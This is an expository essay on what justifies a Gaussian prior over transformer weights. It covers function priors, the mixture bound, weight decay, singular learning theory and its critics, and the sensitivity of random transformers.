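# What justifies a Gaussian prior over transformer weights

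## What does a Gaussian prior over a transformer's weights say about the world?

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the set of probabilities that a learner gives to hypotheses before seeing any data. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability that hypothesis gave to the data, then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior. A neural network fits this scheme if each setting of its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, counts as a hypothesis. The usual prior is Gaussian, with each weight drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero. Developers of language models start training from nearly the same distribution. For example, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the starting weights of OLMo 2, a family of fully open models, were drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, with its tails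 cut off. One can therefore read training as a rough form of Bayesian learning that begins from a Gaussian prior, though how rough is an empirical question.

Nobody has beliefs about a transformer's individual weights, such as whether a particular entry in a twelfth-layer matrix should be 0.01 or −0.03. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), an introduction to the field, says that the weights have no intuitive interpretation and that people favour the Gaussian for its convenient mathematics. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (Fortuin, Ober et al., 2021) calls it the de facto standard and adds that it may not reflect anyone's true beliefs. But weights determine predictions, so a prior over weights is also a prior over predictions, and it makes some predictions far more likely than others. Anyone who adopts it therefore makes an assumption about what data the world is likely to produce,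 even if they haven't worked out what that assumption is. The trained models predict well, so the assumption seems to be a decent one, though nobody chose it for that reason.

### From weights to functions

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every possible next token. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong et al., 2026) describes the standard design. The network first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. An attention step then moves information between positions. It multiplies each position's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares the position's query with the keys of the positions up to that point and averages their values, weighting each value by how well its key matches the query. Next, a multilayer perceptron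 (MLP) processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Layer normalisation rescales the vectors to a standard size before each of these steps, and the network adds each step's output to the existing vector. After many rounds, a last matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Nearly all the weights are entries of these matrices.

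*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) introduced the name "parameter-function map" for the rule that takes a network's weights to the function it computes. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) likewise writes a transformer as a function of both its weights and its input. The map is heavily many-to-one. For example, swapping two hidden units of an MLP, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, changes the list of weights but leaves every output the same.

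Combining the weight prior with this map gives the function prior, the probability of each function when the weights are drawn from the weight prior. For a small enough network, one can estimate it by sampling many weight settings and counting how often each function appears. Valle Pérez and colleagues did this with as many as ten billion samples for a network with seven binary inputs.

A network's predictions depend on its weights only through the function they compute, so a prior over weights affects predictions only through the prior over functions it produces. Wilson and Izmailov write in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) that "the prior over parameters, in isolation, has no meaning." The same Gaussian over weights produces one function prior in a transformer and another in an image network. In the experiments of *What Are Bayesian Neural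 Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), the choice of architecture affected performance much more than the details of the weight distribution did. A weight prior that looks neutral can also strongly favor some functions over others. Li and colleagues found that untrained transformers with random weights strongly favor certain tokens. Some statisticians specify priors over functions directly because, as the review *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) explains, people have better intuitions about functions than about parameters. Language-model developers instead use whatever function prior the architecture and the Gaussian happen to produce.

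### A network with three weights

We can work out the function prior exactly for a very small network. An example is a perceptron, a single unit, with two inputs x₁ and x₂ that are each +1 or −1. It outputs the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where w₁, w₂ and b are independent standard normal variables. There are four possible inputs, so there are sixteen possible functions from inputs to outputs.

The unit's function depends on whether the absolute value of b, w₁ or w₂ exceeds the sum of the other two absolute values. If b's does, the inputs cannot change the sign, and the unit computes one of the two constant functions. If w₁'s does, the output copies or reverses x₁, and the same goes for w₂ and x₂. These six functions are equally probable because the three numbers have the same distribution and each is as likely to be positive as negative.

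In the remaining cases, no number outweighs the other two combined, and exactly one of the four inputs gets a different output from the rest. If all three numbers are positive, the unit computes OR, which is −1 only when both inputs are −1. If only b is negative, it computes AND. The eight combinations of signs give eight functions of this kind (AND and OR with some inputs or outputs reversed), again all equally probable.

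That leaves XOR, which is +1 exactly when the inputs differ, and its negation. The unit can compute neither. *On the capacity of neural networks* (2022) also points out this limit of the single perceptron. The sums for the inputs (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) add up to 2b, and so do the sums for (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). To compute XOR or its negation, both sums in one pair would have to be negative and both sums in the other positive, which is impossible because the two pairs have the same total.

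The probabilities can be calculated by treating (w₁, w₂, b) as a point in three-dimensional space. Each function corresponds to a cone of points with its tip at the origin. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) uses this picture for perceptrons of any size. Under the Gaussian, every direction from the origin is equally likely, so a function's probability is the share of a sphere around the origin that its cone covers. The cone for OR has three flat sides, and each pair of sides meets at an angle of arccos(1/3), about 1.231 radians. It cuts a triangle out of a sphere of radius 1. The area of a triangle on that sphere is the sum of its angles minus π, here 3 × 1.231 − 3.142 = 0.551. Dividing by the area of the whole sphere, 4π, gives a probability of 0.044. The eight functions of this type have a total probability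 of 0.351, which leaves 0.649 for the other six, or 0.108 each.

| Functions | How many | Probability of each, Gaussian weights | Probability of each, uniform over functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constants | 2 | 0.108 | 0.0625 |
| Copy or reverse one input | 4 | 0.108 | 0.0625 |
| AND/OR type | 8 | 0.044 | 0.0625 |
| XOR and its negation | 2 | 0 | 0.0625 |

Before seeing any examples, a learner with this prior expects two inputs that differ in one entry to share a label 61% of the time, and two inputs that differ in both entries to share one 39% of the time. These probabilities depend on the angle between the inputs. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) notes that, for perceptrons in general, the sums that a random weight vector produces on two inputs have a correlation equal to the cosine of that angle. If we count the constant 1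 that multiplies b as a third entry of each input, the cosine is 1/3 for inputs that differ in one entry and −1/3 for inputs that differ in both.

Now suppose the learner sees three labelled examples: (+1, +1) has label +1, (+1, −1) has label +1, and (−1, +1) has label −1. Two functions fit all three, "copy x₁" and an OR-type function that differs from it only on the unseen input (−1, −1). Bayes' rule gives "copy x₁" a posterior probability of 0.108 / (0.108 + 0.044), or about 71%. Under a uniform prior over the sixteen functions it would be 50%, and the learner would have learned nothing about the fourth input from the three examples.

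The uniform prior fails in the same way at any size. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) ran the comparison with seven binary inputs, which allow 128 input strings. A learner that gave every function equal prior probability received the labels of 64 strings and had to predict the other 64. For each of the 2⁶⁴ possible labellings of those remaining strings, exactly one function fit the labels it had received, so it did no better than chance.

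So a learner needs some preference among functions in order to learn. But predicting 71% is an improvement only if functions like "copy x₁" are right more often in the world. If the OR-type function were right just as often, the learner would do worse by predicting 71% than by predicting 50% every time. The No Free Lunch theorems generalise this point by showing that, averaged over all possible targets, every learner does equally badly.

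The example also shows how sensitive the function prior can be to seemingly minor details of the weight prior, even among Gaussians centred on zero. Without b, only the four functions that copy or reverse one input remain, each with probability 1/4. If b has a much wider Gaussian than the other two parameters, the probability of each constant function approaches 1/2. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues saw the same effect of widening b in perceptrons with seven inputs.

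### What it means for a prior to be good

A good prior is one under which the learner predicts well, and there is a simple way to make that exact. Score predictions by log loss: if the learner gave probability p to what then happened, it pays −log₂ p bits. An outcome that it gave probability 1/8 costs 3 bits. The losses on a whole sequence of data D add up to −log₂ P(D), where P(D) is the probability that the learner gave to the sequence in advance. A Bayesian learner gets that number by averaging over its hypotheses. So for any single hypothesis h,

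P(D) = sum over all hypotheses g of P(g) P(D | g) ≥ P(h) P(D | h),

−log₂ P(D) ≤ −log₂ P(D | h) − log₂ P(h).

The first line holds because a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them, and the second takes logarithms. The learner's total log loss therefore exceeds that of any hypothesis h by at most −log₂ P(h), where P(h) is the prior probability of h. This standard result is called the mixture bound, and *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) derives it in the same way. The bound does not require h to be true, and h can be whichever hypothesis looks best in hindsight.

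In the three-weight example, the negative log₂ of the prior probability of "copy x₁" is 3.21 bits. This equals the learner's total log loss if "copy x₁" is the true function, with 2.72 bits from the first three labels and 0.49 from the fourth. The total is 4.51 bits for an AND/OR-type function and infinite for XOR, because a learner that has ruled XOR out will eventually give probability zero to a label that occurs. Under the uniform prior, the total is 4 bits for every function. No prior can make the loss low for every function, because the probabilities must add up to one, so raising some means lowering others. A good prior gives more probability to the hypotheses that predict the actual world well.

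The bound has to be modified for real-valued weights, because any exact setting of the weights has prior probability zero, which makes the bound infinite. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) solves this by using the prior probability of a set of settings instead of a single setting. The set is defined by a setting w* that predicts well and a tolerance ε, and it contains every setting whose log-probabilities are within ε bits of those of w* on every possible input. Over N predictions, the learner's total loss is then at most the loss of w*, plus Nε, plus the negative base-2 logarithm of the set's prior probability. A smaller ε lowers the second term and raises the third. Bushnaq proves this for yes-or-no labels and a uniform prior over a box of weights, where the third term is the logarithm of a ratio of volumes, and remarks that the argument carries over to Gaussian priors. The argument does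 not assume that all the data come from one source, so the bound still holds when the kind of data changes.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* describes a model with about seven billion weights, trained on 4.05 trillion tokens. Suppose that the best set of weights takes 16 bits per weight to encode under the prior, roughly what it takes to store each one in a common number format. The bound then allows a total excess loss of 112 billion bits, or 0.028 bits per training token. With that much data, even a crude prior seems acceptable, provided that some setting of the weights predicts well. But the bound limits only the total excess loss, not when it occurs. A learner that incurred little of that loss in training could still make a vast number of bad predictions on a new kind of text. A much lower bound would rule this out, and would also matter more when there are few examples relative to weights. The bound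 also applies to a learner that averages over its whole posterior, while a trained network is a single setting of the weights.

Ray Solomonoff made the best-known attempt to give high prior probability to everything worth predicting (described in Chedid, 2026, *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*). His approach uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object or computes a function on some fixed universal computer. A string that repeats 01 a million times has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. Most strings of that length have no description much shorter than themselves. Switching to another universal computer changes the complexity by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two. Solomonoff's universal prior comes from running random coin flips as a program on such a computer,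 so a program's probability halves with each added bit. A predictor whose shortest program is K bits long therefore has a prior probability of about 2 to the power −K or more. By the mixture bound, a learner with this prior loses at most about K bits more than that predictor, however long the data go on. Marcus Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, gives an Occam's razor argument that weights of 2 to the power −K are the best choice.

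Nobody can run this learner, because no general procedure can tell whether a program will eventually produce the observed data or run forever without doing so, but it is still a useful standard of comparison. For the functions a transformer can compute, the Gaussian prior over its weights would be nearly as good as the universal prior if the negative log of each function's prior probability, in bits, were at most modestly larger than the function's program length.

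### Weight decay, and where the probability lies

The Gaussian also enters training by a second route. Most developers use weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step, and there is a textbook reason to read this as a Gaussian prior. Let L(w) be the total loss on the training data, in natural-log units, and let ‖w‖ be the weight norm, the root of the sum of the squared weights. With a Gaussian prior of standard deviation σ, the posterior density at w is proportional to exp(−L(w)) × exp(−‖w‖²/2σ²). The most probable setting is therefore the one that minimises

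L(w) + ‖w‖²/2σ².

A gradient step of size η on this sum replaces w by (1 − η/σ²)w − η∇L(w), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and the factor multiplying w produces the weight decay. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) states in general terms that finding the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior is the same as ordinary training with a penalty on squared weights. If the loss is an average over N examples and the penalty is (λ/2)‖w‖², the matching prior has variance 1/(Nλ).

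The correspondence is looser in current practice. Language-model developers mostly train with variants of Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam also rescales the penalty's gradient, so weights with large gradients shrink less, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. The variant AdamW, from *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017), applies the decay separately, at the same rate for every weight. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026) treats AdamW as the closest gradient-based analogue of finding the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior. That seems to overstate the similarity, because when AdamW settles, the rescaled gradient balances the decay, and undoing the rescaling shows that each weight has in effect its own Gaussian, narrower where gradients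 are larger. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* offers a different Bayesian justification, in which the optimiser tracks weights that drift over time and the decay is part of the assumed drift.

According to *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (2026), the official OLMo 2 configuration uses a decay of λ = 0.1 but applies none to the embedding table, the matrix that holds the token vectors. *Olmo 3* (2025) also exempts its embeddings. Zero decay corresponds to an infinitely wide Gaussian, so there is no single prior over all the weights. Putting λ = 0.1 and four trillion tokens into the formula above would give a standard deviation below two millionths, about ten thousand times smaller than that of the distribution used to initialize OLMo 2's weights. The result is this small because AdamW's λ is not on the same scale as the loss.

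Even in the textbook case, the most probable setting of the weights is not representative of draws from the prior. The Gaussian's density is highest where every weight is zero, and a transformer with those weights gives every token the same probability. Random draws are far from that point. The squared norm of a draw is a sum of D independent terms, one per weight, each with mean σ², so the norm is close to σ√D. For a billion weights and σ = 0.02 (ignoring the cut-off tails), that is about 632, and it varies from draw to draw by only about 0.014. The density at zero is higher than at a typical draw by a factor of e to the power of 500 million, but the volume at a distance of about 632 is so much larger that practically all the probability lies there.

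This changes little unless the data constrain most of the weights. The posterior keeps the prior's full spread in directions that don't affect the fit, while the most probable setting is zero in those directions. A sample from the posterior can therefore be very far from the weights that a perfect weight-decay procedure would find.

In the three-weight unit, the prior density is highest at zero, the shared tip of all fourteen functions' cones. "Copy x₁" and OR therefore have the same most probable weights, and one is more than twice as probable as the other because its cone is wider. Likewise, in a network with billions of weights, the prior probability of a set of good settings depends on how much of the prior's volume the set fills, which can't be determined from the norm of any one setting in it.

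## What does singular learning theory explain about this prior, and what does it leave open?

By the mixture bound, a function is easy to learn only if the prior gives it a decent share of the probability. Singular learning theory, a general theory of Bayesian statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe and collaborators, explains why certain functions can keep a decent share however many weights the network has, even though a large network can compute an enormous number of functions. Its main results hold for almost any smooth prior over the weights, so they give no particular reason to choose a Gaussian.

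### The dilution problem

Lucius Bushnaq described the worry in a 2024 LessWrong discussion under the post *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries*. Suppose a learner assigns probability 0.8/N to each of N hypotheses and the remaining 0.2 to explanations outside the set. The data then rule out all but one of the N hypotheses. The remaining hypothesis predicted the data with certainty, while the outside explanations gave them a probability of 1 in 1,000. If N is 1,000, the remaining hypothesis has a posterior probability of 80%. If N is a million, its posterior is only 0.4%, so the learner dismisses the right answer because it started with so many hypotheses.

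If every setting of a network's weights is a separate hypothesis, a network with k weights stored as 32-bit numbers has 2^(32k) hypotheses. Under a uniform prior, specifying one of them takes 32k bits, and each extra weight adds another 32. By this reasoning, larger networks should learn worse. Bushnaq thinks nobody should use such a prior, and that a sensible one would follow Kolmogorov complexity, or at least wouldn't give every hypothesis a probability that shrinks to zero as the number of hypotheses grows.

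Classical statistics has a version of the same penalty. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for comparing models, scores a model with d weights by

n × (average loss) + (d/2) log n,

where n is the number of examples and lower is better. Each weight costs half of log n because n examples typically determine a weight to a precision of about 1/√n. For the four trillion tokens of OLMo 2's training data, that comes to about 21 bits per weight. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, point out that anyone who trusted this criterion would almost never choose a deep network. They also explain why nobody should trust it here. The derivation assumes that different weights always give different predictions, and in neural networks they often don't.

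### Many settings, one function

Under a uniform prior, adding weights to a network lowers the probability only of functions that depend on those weights. For example, a toy network with two weights that can each take ten values has 100 settings. If it computes function A whenever the first weight is 0, and function B only when both weights have particular values, A has a probability of 10% and B has 1%. Adding a third ten-valued weight raises the number of settings to 1,000. If the new weight makes no difference to A, 100 of those settings compute A, so its probability is still 10%. If B needs the third weight to have a particular value as well, its probability falls to 0.1%.

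Real networks have plenty of this freedom. If all the outgoing weights of a hidden unit are zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the output. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet separates such cases from the symmetries that a network has almost everywhere. For some common kinds of unit, for example, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged. A symmetry that every function shares does little to favour one over another, but some functions leave many more weights free than others do, and this difference matters for the function prior.

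### The learning coefficient

Because real weights are continuous, the theory replaces counting with volume. Let K(w) be the extra log loss per prediction, on average, of a network with weights w compared with a predictor that knows the true probabilities. Let V(t) be the prior probability that K(w) is less than t. Watanabe proved that, under fairly general conditions and sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor,

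V(t) ≈ c × t^λ

as the tolerance t shrinks, where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. If it is small, one can demand much more accuracy and still keep much of the prior probability.

Suppose a single weight w has a uniform prior on the interval from −1 to 1. If K(w) = w², a tolerance of 0.0001 allows values of w between −0.01 and 0.01, which is 1% of the interval. If K(w) = w⁴, the same tolerance allows values between −0.1 and 0.1, which is 10%.

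| Error K(w) | Tolerance | Prior probability, uniform | Prior probability, standard Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0080 |
| w² | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 0.000080 |
| w⁴ | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.080 |
| w⁴ | 0.00000001 | 0.01 | 0.0080 |

Making the tolerance 10,000 times smaller divides the probability by 100 for w² and by only 10 for w⁴, so λ is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. If the error is a sum of squares of several weights, each square adds 1/2 to λ. In the interview, Murfet gives the example of a model with ten weights whose error involves only eight of them, so λ is 4. If all d weights contribute a square, λ is d/2, which is the most it can be when some setting of the weights matches the truth exactly. Murfet and colleagues therefore treat 2λ as the effective number of weights, though it need not be a whole number.

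Watanabe's free energy formula puts λ where the classical criterion has d/2. The free energy is −log P(D), the Bayesian learner's total log loss on the training data, here in natural-log units. To leading order,

−log P(D) ≈ n L(w₀) + λ log n,

where L(w₀) is the average loss of the best weights on those data. A rough argument shows where the second term comes from. After n examples, weights with an error well above 1/n have fallen far behind the best ones, so the posterior keeps mainly the weights with K(w) below about 1/n. Their prior probability is V(1/n), or about c × n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of that is λ log n − log c. So λ log n is the main part of the prior cost of a good enough set of weights, and it can stay modest in a network with a huge number of weights. This is the theory's answer to the dilution problem.

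The formula also gives the error on new data. When n grows by one, λ log n grows by about λ/n, which is the learner's expected extra loss on the next prediction if it averages over its whole posterior. If the learner instead uses only the most probable setting of the weights, the error also falls in proportion to 1/n, but Murfet and colleagues note that the constant is generally larger than λ.

While data are scarce, a Bayesian learner will also prefer a region of weights with a worse fit if its coefficient λ is small enough. Suppose one region fits perfectly with λ = 5, and another has a loss 0.01 higher per example with λ = 4. The second has the lower free energy until 0.01n exceeds log n, at about 650 examples, and then the posterior moves to the first. Murfet told Filan that transformers with about three million weights also go through four or five distinct stages in training, but that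 there is no rigorous justification yet for extending the prediction from Bayesian learning to ordinary training.

### Where the shape of the prior enters

In the one-weight table, replacing the uniform prior with a standard Gaussian multiplies every entry by about 0.8, the ratio of the two densities near zero. This changes c but not λ. Murfet and colleagues point out more generally that the prior doesn't affect the exponent λ as long as it is nonzero at the best weights. In the free energy formula, changing the prior changes the term −log c, which doesn't grow with n and so isn't one of the leading terms. The leading terms are therefore the same for every well-behaved prior and can't explain why one would be better than another.

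At realistic amounts of data, the omitted constant can be large. If the best value of the single weight is moved to 0.1, so that the error is (w − 0.1)², and the prior is a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.02, the prior probability of an error below 0.0001 is about 0.0000034. That is roughly 3,000 times less than under the uniform prior, a penalty of 11.5 bits. The coefficient is still 1/2, and its term in the formula takes more than eight million examples to reach 11.5 bits. Such differences could add up over a transformer's billions of weights.

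Dmitry Vaintrob raises a related concern in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. The formula is exact in the limit of infinite data, but for high-dimensional systems such as neural networks, its error with finite data could be very large, perhaps exponential in the number of weights. Murfet considers this an empirical matter and reports that the formula has worked surprisingly well in toy models with fairly little data. It remains unknown whether it works as well for large language models.

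### The 2024 exchange

In the discussion where Bushnaq raised the dilution problem, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel argued that singular learning theory was important. Bushnaq replied that the theory mostly shows how a prior over weights converts into a prior over hypotheses. A network's prior could turn out to be properly spread even with a vast number of weights, so it was "no longer obviously wrong in this specific way." But the theory didn't explain what makes a Gaussian over a transformer's weights, in Bushnaq's words, "a good starting guess for how the universe works."

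Gietelink Oldenziel answered that the theory's central insight isn't about priors, because the prior is almost irrelevant under weak conditions. The one-weight example supports this only for the learning coefficient. Bushnaq objected that the conditions are not weak. They require the prior to be spread smoothly over the weights, and any such prior would suffer from dilution if every weight setting computed a different function. The prior's shape can be ignored only because so many weight settings compute the same function.

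Gietelink Oldenziel later came to agree with this, partly under Bushnaq's influence, and added a note to the reply explaining the change with an argument about padding. Suppose every string of L bits is equally likely, and each is run as a program on a machine that ignores anything after the program's end. A program of K bits leaves L − K bits free, so 2^(L − K) of the strings run it, and its probability is 2^(−K). A uniform distribution over codes that are longer than they need to be therefore gives essentially the universal prior. In Gietelink Oldenziel's revised view, this is the essence of singular learning theory, which makes it possible to study the same effect in continuous models.

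The free energy formula doesn't guarantee that a transformer's shorter programs leave correspondingly more weights free. The Gaussian prior would have a strong justification if transformer weights worked like padded programs, but the padding argument relies on a machine that can run any program and ignores all the unused bits. A transformer's layers are a different kind of machine.

Bushnaq also pointed to two gaps in the usual derivation. It treats all the weights that fit the training data as one hypothesis, even though some of them may behave differently on other inputs. It also assumes that some setting of the weights is exactly true, which nobody believes of a language model trained on the internet. Gietelink Oldenziel replied that Watanabe's second book deals with models that don't contain the truth. The first gap matters more for a model that people use on new kinds of text, and Bushnaq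 later derived the bound that doesn't need training and test data to come from the same distribution.

### Short programs and robust programs

Even for programs, the learning coefficient depends on more than length. Suppose a machine misreads a particular symbol of its program with small probability ε each time it reads that symbol, and the learner treats ε as an adjustable weight. If one misreading ruins the output, the probability of a wrong output is proportional to ε. With noisy data, K scales as the square of that probability, and therefore as ε², so the symbol adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient.

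If the machine instead reads the symbol three times and takes the majority, the output is wrong only if at least two readings are wrong, which has a probability of about 3ε². The square of this probability grows as ε⁴, so the symbol adds only 1/4. These are the same two exponents as in the one-weight table. If two programs are equally long and equally accurate, a Bayesian learner with enough data would therefore prefer the one that can correct its own errors while running, even if the correction makes it slower.

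Nobody knows whether this preference carries over to trained networks. One possible sign is the "backup heads" that researchers have seen in transformers, which are attention components that take over when another component stops working. A low learning coefficient doesn't simply mean a short program, and a prior that favours robust programs might be better or worse than one that favours short programs, depending on the data.

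### Skalse's objection

Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) argues that the theory does not explain generalisation in neural networks. Skalse thinks an explanation must show why networks perform well after relatively little data, since classical learning theory already covers the limit of infinite data. With little data, performance depends on the learner's inductive bias, which for a Bayesian learner comes from its prior and its parameter-function map. Singular learning theory abstracts away from both, so it can't explain why the bias is a good one. It guarantees that the learner will do well by the standards of its own prior, but this is reassuring only if we already think that prior fits real problems.

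Skalse's example is a learner with fifteen weights that computes

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴.

Many functions fit the single data point f(1) = 1, including the constant 1 and the powers of x up to x⁴. Skalse claims that the learner will lean towards the more complex functions because x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient.

The arithmetic doesn't support this particular claim. Matching any of these functions over a range of inputs means getting five numbers right, θ₁ and the four products. Under a smooth prior, the probability that one of these numbers lies within s of its target shrinks in proportion to s, apart from logarithmic factors, whether the number is a single weight or a product of five. Each number adds 1/2 to λ, so all of these functions have λ = 5/2. The logarithmic factors even favour the constant function, because a product of several random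 weights is close to 0 more often than it is close to 1.

A different learner does support Skalse's point. Let f(x) = u + (1 + v³)x⁴, with two weights u and v. It computes x⁴ at u = 0, v = 0 and the constant 1 at u = 1, v = −1, and both fit the data point. Near the first setting, the error behaves like u² + v⁶, so λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. Near the second, small changes in v have a proportional effect, so λ = 1. The more complex function has the lower coefficient, and this learner satisfies the theory's assumptions. In the comments on Skalse's post, Murfet was unsure about the coefficients in the original example but agreed that one can build such learners. Liam Carroll, who had written an introduction to the theory, called the example pathological and expected λ to track Kolmogorov complexity reasonably well in practice. Skalse agreed with both remarks but maintained that the link between λ and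 simplicity in neural networks is an assumption the theory does not supply.

Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected that the theory doesn't ignore the parameter-function map, because λ depends on the map, the prior and the true distribution together. He is right, and the λ/n result does describe generalisation. But the theorems hold for any value of λ. To show that a transformer generalises well on English text, we would need to show that λ is small in that case, which the general theory can't do.

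Murfet's reply divides the puzzle into two questions. The first is how a model with a huge number of weights can generalise well at all, given the classical penalty for each weight. Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to resolving this, subject to doubts about the infinite-data limit and the difference between Bayesian learning and ordinary training. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on the data people care about. Murfet grants that the theory offers no deep reason for this. Apart from some results on simple networks, such as a bound on λ for linear networks of any depth, its theorems don't distinguish neural networks from other models of the same general type. Murfet still thinks the theory reduces the problem to a more precise one, namely why λ is low for neural networks on natural data. Skalse accepted the division and called it an exact statement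 of the criticism.

Popular accounts have often conflated the two. The title of Jesse Hoogland's *Neural Networks Generalize Because of This One Weird Trick* (2023) suggests an answer to the harder question, although Hoogland lists the gap between Bayesian inference and actual training as the biggest source of doubt. Murfet admitted he had met people who believed that the theory had resolved it. The summary of *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a more recent talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, still states flatly that the theory explains why neural networks generalise.

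A commenter on Skalse's post sketched a possible fuller answer. If a network with three hidden units generated the data and the learner has four, the learner can switch off its fourth unit and let some of that unit's weights vary freely, or it can split one unit's work between two. If a network with four units had generated the data, the learner would have neither option. So λ is lower when the data come from a smaller network, and Murfet and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with simple networks. Skalse replied that this assumes the network's bias matches the world. The commenter answered that it assumes only that small networks describe the world's processes better than large ones do. Skalse relies on a similar assumption, that real problems mostly come from short programs, and says that mathematics alone can't establish it.

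## What does a transformer with random weights compute?

Whether a transformer's function prior suits the world depends on which functions it favours. Valle Pérez and colleagues could estimate the function prior directly by sampling because their networks had only seven binary inputs. With longer inputs, no sample is large enough, because there are 2^(2^N) ways to label all the strings of N bits with yes or no. For N = 20, that number has more than 300,000 digits. Researchers therefore sample transformers with random weights and measure a property of the functions they compute, most often sensitivity.

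### Sensitivity

A function's sensitivity at an input string is the number of single-bit flips that change its output. Averaging over all strings gives the function's average sensitivity. Kövér and colleagues also use the sensitivity profile, which counts how many strings have sensitivity 0, how many have sensitivity 1, and so on up to N. They apply it mainly to three functions. PARITY depends on whether the number of ones is even, FIRST copies the first bit, and MAJORITY is 1 if the string has more ones than zeros. For strings of five bits, the numbers are:

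| Function | Average sensitivity | Strings with sensitivity 0 (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 32 |
| FIRST | 1 | 0 |
| MAJORITY | 1.875 | 12 |
| PARITY | 5 | 0 |
| Labels from coin flips (expected values) | 2.5 | 1 |

Flipping one bit can change the output of MAJORITY only when the bits split three to two. This is true of 20 of the 32 strings, and for each of them three of the five possible flips change the output.

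The profile can distinguish functions with the same average sensitivity. In the three-weight unit described earlier, "copy x₁" and OR both average 1. But copying has sensitivity 1 at every input, while OR has sensitivity 0 at (+1, +1), because flipping either entry alone leaves the output at +1.

### Random transformers and random LSTMs

In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared random transformers with random LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one token at a time. They drew between 75 and 1,000 networks for each configuration and estimated each one's average sensitivity, mostly on strings of 20 bits. They divided each estimate by the string length, so a function whose labels are chosen by coin flips scores about 1/2.

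When every weight was drawn from a uniform distribution between −10 and 10, or from a Gaussian with standard deviation 10, the transformers clustered at very low sensitivity. The LSTMs were clearly higher, though still below 1/2. In practice, training doesn't start from weights that large. With Xavier initialisation, a practical scheme that sets the standard deviation to one over the square root of the number of hidden units, both kinds of network had low sensitivity and the transformers were only somewhat lower. So the large gap between the architectures is partly due to unrealistic weights, but transformers have low sensitivity even with realistic ones.

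Bhattamishra and colleagues point out that a Bayesian learner would carry this preference for low sensitivity into its posterior. They also trained both kinds of network in the ordinary way on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. Both reached near-zero training error, but the transformers again learned functions with much lower sensitivity.

### Why one bit moves the output so little

Kövér and colleagues set out to explain this mathematically. Their transformer reads N bits followed by an end marker, and its yes-or-no answer comes from the final vector at the end marker. The token vectors and position codes are fixed, and the remaining weights lie in a bounded region.

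Attention dilutes the effect of a single bit. Because the weights are bounded, the attention scores are bounded however long the input is, so the softmax gives each position a share of at most a constant divided by N. When a bit flips, the vector at its own position can change a lot, but every other position receives the change only through attention, scaled down to order 1/N. The end marker never flips, so its vector also changes by order 1/N. This holds in later layers because the end marker receives a 1/N share of one large change plus an average of many small ones.

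Layer normalisation doesn't undo the dilution as long as its small stabilising constant, ε, is positive. It divides each vector by √(variance + ε), where the variance is that of the vector's own entries and ε prevents division by zero. If the entries are almost equal, the division magnifies small differences, but by at most 1/√ε in each layer. This bound doesn't depend on N, so the output still moves by at most a constant over N.

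The researchers count a transformer as computing a function only if, for a fixed margin ξ > 0, its output is at least ξ when the answer is yes and at most −ξ when it is no. A flip that changes the answer must therefore move the output by at least 2ξ. No flip can do that once N is large enough, so the transformer can then compute only constant functions with this margin. This holds for every setting of the weights in the region, including trained ones.

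These lengths may be absurdly large, though. A common choice of ε is 0.00001, which makes 1/√ε about 316. For a network with six layers, the bound multiplies twelve factors of about this size, which gives roughly 10^30, so the bound by itself rules out nothing at any length people use.

### The theorem for a constant of zero

When ε is zero, layer normalisation can magnify its input without limit. Transformers with layer normalisation can compute PARITY with the right weights, and Kövér and colleagues ask how much of the weight space those weights occupy.

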